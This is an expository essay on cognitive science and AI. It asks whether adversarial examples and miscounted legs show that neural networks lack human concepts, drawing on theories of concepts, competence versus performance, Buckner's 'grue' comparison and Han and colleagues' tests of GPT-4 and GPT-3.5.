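Researchers have also tried to correct the mismatch directly, by teaching models which things people find similar. In a common task, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out, so guessing would match another person's choice a third of the time. A model does the same task by giving each pair of pictures a similarity score, s. It picks one pair as the most alike, and the third picture is the odd one out. The probability of picking a pair is e^s for that pair divided by the sum of e^s over all three pairs. If a cat and a dog score 2 and each scores 0 with a lorry, the model leaves out the lorry with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79%. Training can then adjust the scores until these probabilities match people's choices.

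Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in 2023, as Burgert and colleagues report, that a model's agreement with human concepts depends more on what it learns from than on its size. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust several leading vision models. Those models captured fine distinctions but did not organise them into broader groups as people do, and the researchers wanted to correct this.

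The adjusted models matched people's choices more closely on a range of similarity tasks. They also became more accurate on several other tasks, including some with pictures unlike those in their training data. This suggests that learning what people find similar can make a model less sensitive to surface changes. It does not show that the models resist perturbations optimised by an attacker, since unusual pictures are a different and usually easier test.

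The gain may not extend to essential changes. People asked to choose the odd one out from a normal dog, a five-legged dog and a lorry would presumably choose the lorry, and a model trained on that answer would learn to represent the two dogs as alike. That would help it answer "What animal is this?" but not count the legs. The students in Thibaut and Dupont's experiment classified shapes by one feature and judged their similarity by another, so a model could learn people's similarity judgements perfectly and still lack the feature needed to answer a particular question. To find out, researchers would have to test the adjusted models on pairs of pictures that people find very similar but give different answers about.

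## Whether the failures show that machines lack human concepts

A network that classifies an altered image of a panda as a gibbon, or still labels a digit as a 3 after 20 changed pixels have turned it into a 5, does not seem to have the concept of a panda or a 3. This impression can be stated as an argument with two premises.

1. A system has a concept only if it applies the concept by the features that matter to it.
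2. Current models change their judgement when those features stay the same, or keep it when those features change.
3. Therefore, current models lack the concept.

The argument has to be about a particular concept. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs has recognised the dog, so if its error shows that it lacks a concept, the missing concept is that of a leg or of the number five. A model that overlooks "not" in a review of a kettle may have trouble with negation, but its answer isn't evidence about whether it has the concept of a kettle. The panda and digit examples are better evidence, because in them the model has to judge whether the concept itself applies.

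### What it takes to have a concept

Whether the first premise is true depends on what a concept is. On the definitional theory, a concept is a set of conditions that all its members, and nothing else, meet. For triangles, the conditions are being a closed figure and having three straight sides. On the prototype theory, a concept is a summary of the features its members tend to have, and a thing belongs if it resembles the summary closely enough. On the theory-based view, a concept is part of a person's beliefs about why things have their features.

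Eleanor Rosch's research in the 1970s supplied much of the evidence against definitions. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts, people consider a goldfish a more typical fish than an eel, although both meet any definition of a fish equally well. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed that typical members share many features with other members and few with outsiders. For example, chickens are common, but people don't consider them very typical birds, partly because they can't fly.

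Typicality alone does not show that a concept lacks a definition. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) cites a 1983 study by Armstrong and colleagues in which membership could seem ambiguous even for odd and even numbers, and concludes that formal concepts can have fuzzy boundaries. But someone who hesitates over 57, or finds it a poorer example of an odd number than 3, can still settle the matter by dividing it by two. That person has the exact concept but uses something looser for quick judgements.

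If concepts are definitions, the first premise implies that most people lack the concept of a dog, since hardly anyone can state conditions that all dogs meet and nothing else does.

If concepts are prototypes, the premise becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a person gives shape a weight of 0.8 and skin texture a weight of 0.2 when identifying an animal, and a network does the reverse. Both give an ordinary cat a score of 1 for "cat". The person gives a cat with an elephant's skin 0.8, and the network gives it 0.2. The two use the same features and agree about every ordinary cat and elephant. Prototype theory sets no threshold at which badly chosen weights amount to a missing concept.

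The theory-based view is the most demanding. *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) reports a version by Rehder, in which people categorise a thing by inferring how a supposed essence produced the features they observe. A classifier that only returns labels makes no such inference, so on this view it would lack the concept of a cat even if it never made a mistake. Its failures would therefore add no evidence that it lacks the concept.

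People also use unreliable cues when they apply concepts. Most of Asplin's seven-year-olds judged the altered animals by their appearance, but few would say those children had no concept of a raccoon. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. If the first premise requires a system always to judge by the right features, it encourages that habit.

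It is more plausible that a system must usually judge by essential features, but this weaker premise supports only the conclusion that a model has the concept less fully than people do. It also allows that their mistakes differ in kind. A child who goes by a stripe and a smell is using cues that anyone can recognise as skunk-like, while the perturbation added to the panda image gives a person no reason to say "gibbon".

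### Knowing something and using it

The second premise describes behaviour, and a system can perform badly on a test of something it knows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

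Psychologists distinguish a missing capacity from a failure to show it by removing other possible causes of the failure. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor control of their hands could explain that. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. In other cases the failure remains. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar, which is better evidence of a missing capacity than an inability to speak.

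Some comparisons between people and networks have a similar obstacle on the human side. Firestone points out that certain perturbations are smaller than the brightness steps an ordinary 8-bit display can show, so a viewer never receives the altered image. Even when the display does show the change, the eye may not detect it. These limits explain why people do not share the network's error, but not why the network makes it. They also do little to explain over-invariance. When changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, the person and the network both receive the changed pixels, but only the person's answer changes.

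Firestone's own example of a missing competence is judging whether two shapes in a simple drawing are the same. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image networks on such tasks. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but all nine were at or near chance on sameness. On one version, people learn the task from about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Limits of human eyesight can't explain why people did better, and neither can the answer options, because people and networks chose from the same two. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability, though he mentions another design that solved the problem inefficiently.

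Vision-language models that miscount legs seem more like the babies, because the evidence they need is often present inside them. But information inside a system counts as knowledge only if the system itself can use it once any interference is removed. An image file also contains the number of legs, and nobody would say it has the concept of five. When Wang and colleagues blocked the models' representation of the familiar animal, the models counted legs better, so they could use the information for some pictures. The remaining errors may reflect a weaker ability to count.

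Alam's games are a clearer case of hidden competence. Models could follow a rule when it used made-up words, but when it used "wins" and "loses", the usual meanings of those words interfered.

Interference of this kind is less obviously a mere limit on performance. A baby's clumsy hands are unrelated to its knowledge of gravity, but a model's expectation of four legs comes from what it has learned about dogs. A critic can fairly say that this expectation is part of how the model applies its concepts. Defenders of a model's competence could also use Firestone's distinction to dismiss any failure, unless they have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

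Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, found a way to measure how much of its knowledge a model uses. They asked people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge arguments such as "Cats have property P, so lions have property P". An older psychological formula predicts how strong people find such an argument by averaging the premise animal's similarity to the conclusion animal and its average similarity to all the animals in the domain.

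Suppose the domain contains only cats, lions and giraffes, whose similarities to a cat are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The average is 0.7. The argument from cats to lions has a strength of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, and the argument from cats to giraffes has a strength of (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5.

Han and colleagues had each model rate how similar the animals, birds or vehicles were, put the ratings into the formula, and compared the results with the model's direct judgements of the arguments. For GPT-3.5, the formula matched people's judgements better than the direct judgements did on four of six sets of arguments with specific conclusions, and worse on none. GPT-3.5 therefore had knowledge of similarity that it was not fully using. For GPT-4, the formula was better on three sets and worse on two, so there was little sign of unused knowledge.

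But when the conclusion was general, such as "all mammals have property P", GPT-4's direct judgements were often worse than GPT-3.5's. Han and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's later training, which rewarded answers people approved of, made its answers more cautious about generalising from one or two animals. If that caution explains the worse judgements, a tester who looked only at them would have underestimated GPT-4's knowledge.

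### Different concepts, or the same ones in part

Even if both premises were true, the models might still have a different concept, or part of the human one.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes what a concept enables someone to do instead of defining what it is. A person who has a concept can decide fairly reliably which things it applies to, and can use it to carry out tasks. Both abilities come in degrees, so a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so new human concepts, such as "smartphone", appear all the time.

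A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shape that makes something a sweater, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in one collection of images. Freiesleben concludes that networks use a mixture of all these.

Part of his evidence is that engineers can adapt a network trained for one task to another with few new examples, which would not work if it had learned only the quirks of one collection. A method called TCAV provides more direct evidence of human concepts. Researchers give a network pictures that do and do not show something red, for example, and find the direction in its internal values that separates the two groups. They then move the values for other pictures along that direction and see whether the answers change. They found that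 one network used colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another used a person's gender to recognise aprons.

The method is biased towards human concepts, because researchers must supply examples of whatever they look for. They can also mislabel what they find. If all the basketballs in the examples are orange and nothing else is, the direction they label "basketball" may stand for "orange".

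Freiesleben uses adversarial examples as evidence on the other side, and identifies two things that are missing. The first is the order of importance among features. A panda's shape should overrule a gibbon-like texture in part of its fur. The second is the causal role of features. In one case, an applicant could become eligible for a loan by buying a bird. People with more pets may be more likely to repay their loans, but buying a pet does not make anyone more creditworthy. These criticisms are more precise than "it lacks the concept", and a system could have both faults and still have much of what the concept requires.

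A network may spread a concept over many units, so failing to find it in one place is not evidence that it is absent. Freiesleben accepts the claim that a single unit stands for something, such as an aeroplane, only if the unit is active when the thing is present and removing or altering the unit disrupts the network's use of the concept. In the best-known study, even the best-matching units overlapped by only about 30% with the regions where people saw the thing. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. The same conditions apply to the miscounted dog. If the number five is present in a model's internal values but changing it would not alter the answer, the model does not represent the number in Freiesleben's sense.

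### "Grue" and the light on the finches

Buckner considers the possibility that networks have useful concepts people lack, and compares it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain time t or blue after it. If t lies in the future, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colours for emeralds after t.

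Needing to mention a time to define "grue" is no reason to reject it, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is established in their practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this defence of human categories rests on their usefulness, and that a network's unfamiliar features might be useful too, perhaps more so in a science such as the study of protein folding.

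The comparison partly fits adversarial examples. In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and a faint texture may both indicate the species. The two disagree only in altered photographs, just as "green" and "grue" disagree about emeralds only after t. But anyone would expect "grue" to fail after t, whereas the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied continued to work on new photographs. These features fail when somebody alters the picture to make them fail. Relying on them for unaltered photographs is reasonable in a way that relying on "grue" is not.

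A feature that predicts well may still not belong to the thing it predicts. Buckner calls such features artefacts, meaning by-products of a process rather than things people make. A lens flare shows where the light in a photograph came from, but its form depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine. During his time there, the disturbance happened nowhere else, so it predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest. He suspects that some features that networks use are by-products of their own processing.

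A feature that people cannot see may still be real. Many animals have a kind of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to a person may stand out to a bird. Buckner therefore proposes that researchers find out how a feature arises, check whether different methods also find it, and see what happens when they change it.

The invented example of the finch and wren photographs shows how these checks work. The origin of the feature is known, because the finches were photographed in slightly better light, which made their pictures brighter. Checking whether different methods find the same feature gives the wrong result, because any number of network designs would find the same brightness in the same pictures. Only photographs from another source would show that brightness is not a reliable way to tell finches from wrens.

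Changing a feature to see whether the species changes doesn't show which features are signs of the species. Painting a finch's pale breast patch on a wren doesn't make it a finch, any more than brightening the picture does, yet a birdwatcher is right to use the patch. Buckner allows that requiring the species to change with the feature may be too strict. A better test is to change the bird and see whether the feature changes. If a wren replaces the finch under the same light, the patch disappears from the picture but the brightness stays, so only the patch is a sign of the species.

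In this case the artefact comes from the collection of pictures rather than the network's processing, so the example supports only part of Buckner's suggestion. A by-product of processing should disappear when a different kind of network processes the same pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found that several network designs learned many of the same non-robust features, which is evidence that those features are not by-products of processing, although the designs had much in common. A classifier that relies on brightness has still learned a real distinction, between pictures taken in better and worse light, so it has a concept, but the wrong one for the question.

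### Raccoons and coffeepots

Language models can explain their answers, so researchers can ask whether they reason about categories as the theory-based view says people do. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 two of Keil's transformation stories and Rips's question about a round object three inches across. They told the models that the questions had no right or wrong answers and asked them to explain their answers. The table shows the one answer that Han and colleagues report from each model.

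| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A raccoon altered to look and smell like a skunk | Still a raccoon | Both a raccoon and a skunk |
| A coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder | Bird feeder | Bird feeder |
| A three-inch round object: pizza or quarter? | Quarter | Quarter |

GPT-4's first two answers match those of Keil's older children, who said that the animal was still the same kind of thing but the artefact was not. GPT-4 also gave the expected reason, that surgery does not change an animal's genetic makeup. GPT-3.5 said that the animal was both a skunk and a raccoon, because it looked like a skunk but was genetically a raccoon. That resembles the answer many people gave Tobia and colleagues about gold and water, so it is not clearly worse than GPT-4's.

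Both models disagreed with most human participants about the round object. Han and colleagues still give GPT-4 credit because it suggested that the object might be an oversized novelty quarter. This seems generous, since GPT-4 also argued that three inches is closer to a quarter's size than a pizza's, and the question was designed to detect that kind of reasoning from similarity.

A single answer to each question doesn't show how often a model would get it right, and Han and colleagues warn that such well-known questions have probably appeared in the training data in some form. They refer to a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues for a more extensive analysis. Reversing the story, so that surgeons make a skunk look like a raccoon, would be a simple precaution, because a model that had only memorised "still a raccoon" would then be wrong. Memorised answers would help even less with stories about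 unfamiliar animals, like Asplin's hoatzin.

Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on arguments in which the reason for a property matters more than overall similarity. People are more convinced that German shepherds can bite through wire when told that poodles can than when told that dobermanns can, presumably because poodles seem less likely to manage it. GPT-4 chose the argument from dobermanns, citing their closer similarity to German shepherds in strength. Its answers followed similarity in all four arguments of this kind. Yet it correctly answered that a property is more likely to pass from carrots to rabbits than from rabbits to carrots, because rabbits eat carrots. These were again single answers from a 2023 model, but they suggest that GPT-4 could reason about causes in some cases and relied on similarity in others.

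### The right criterion in words and the wrong answer to a picture

Suppose a model says that the number of legs depends on how many are visible, and then answers "four" for a picture of a dog with five. On Freiesleben's account, the model has part of what the concept requires, because it can explain the criterion, but lacks another part, because it cannot reliably apply the criterion to a picture. Similarly, a person who has read a music textbook may be able to explain which notes make up a minor chord but be unable to recognise one by ear. This person seems to have a partial understanding of what a minor chord is.

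The statement counts in the model's favour only so far as it is more than a repeated phrase. GPT-4 rightly mentioned strength in its answer about the dogs but drew the wrong conclusion from it, even though there was no picture to misread. A tester can check whether a model can apply a criterion it has stated by describing new cases in words, such as a dog with two front legs and three back legs.

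If the model gets those cases right but the pictures wrong, it has trouble getting the count from the picture, and the failure is weak evidence about whether it understands the question. If it also fails in words, the evidence that it doesn't understand is stronger. Alam made a similar comparison by typing out his game boards, which ruled out a misread picture as the explanation.

Giving models the criterion is also not enough to correct their answers, since the warning in CounterCount did so and helped only a little. A model's explanation of how it counts legs is therefore poor evidence of what it will answer when shown a five-legged dog.
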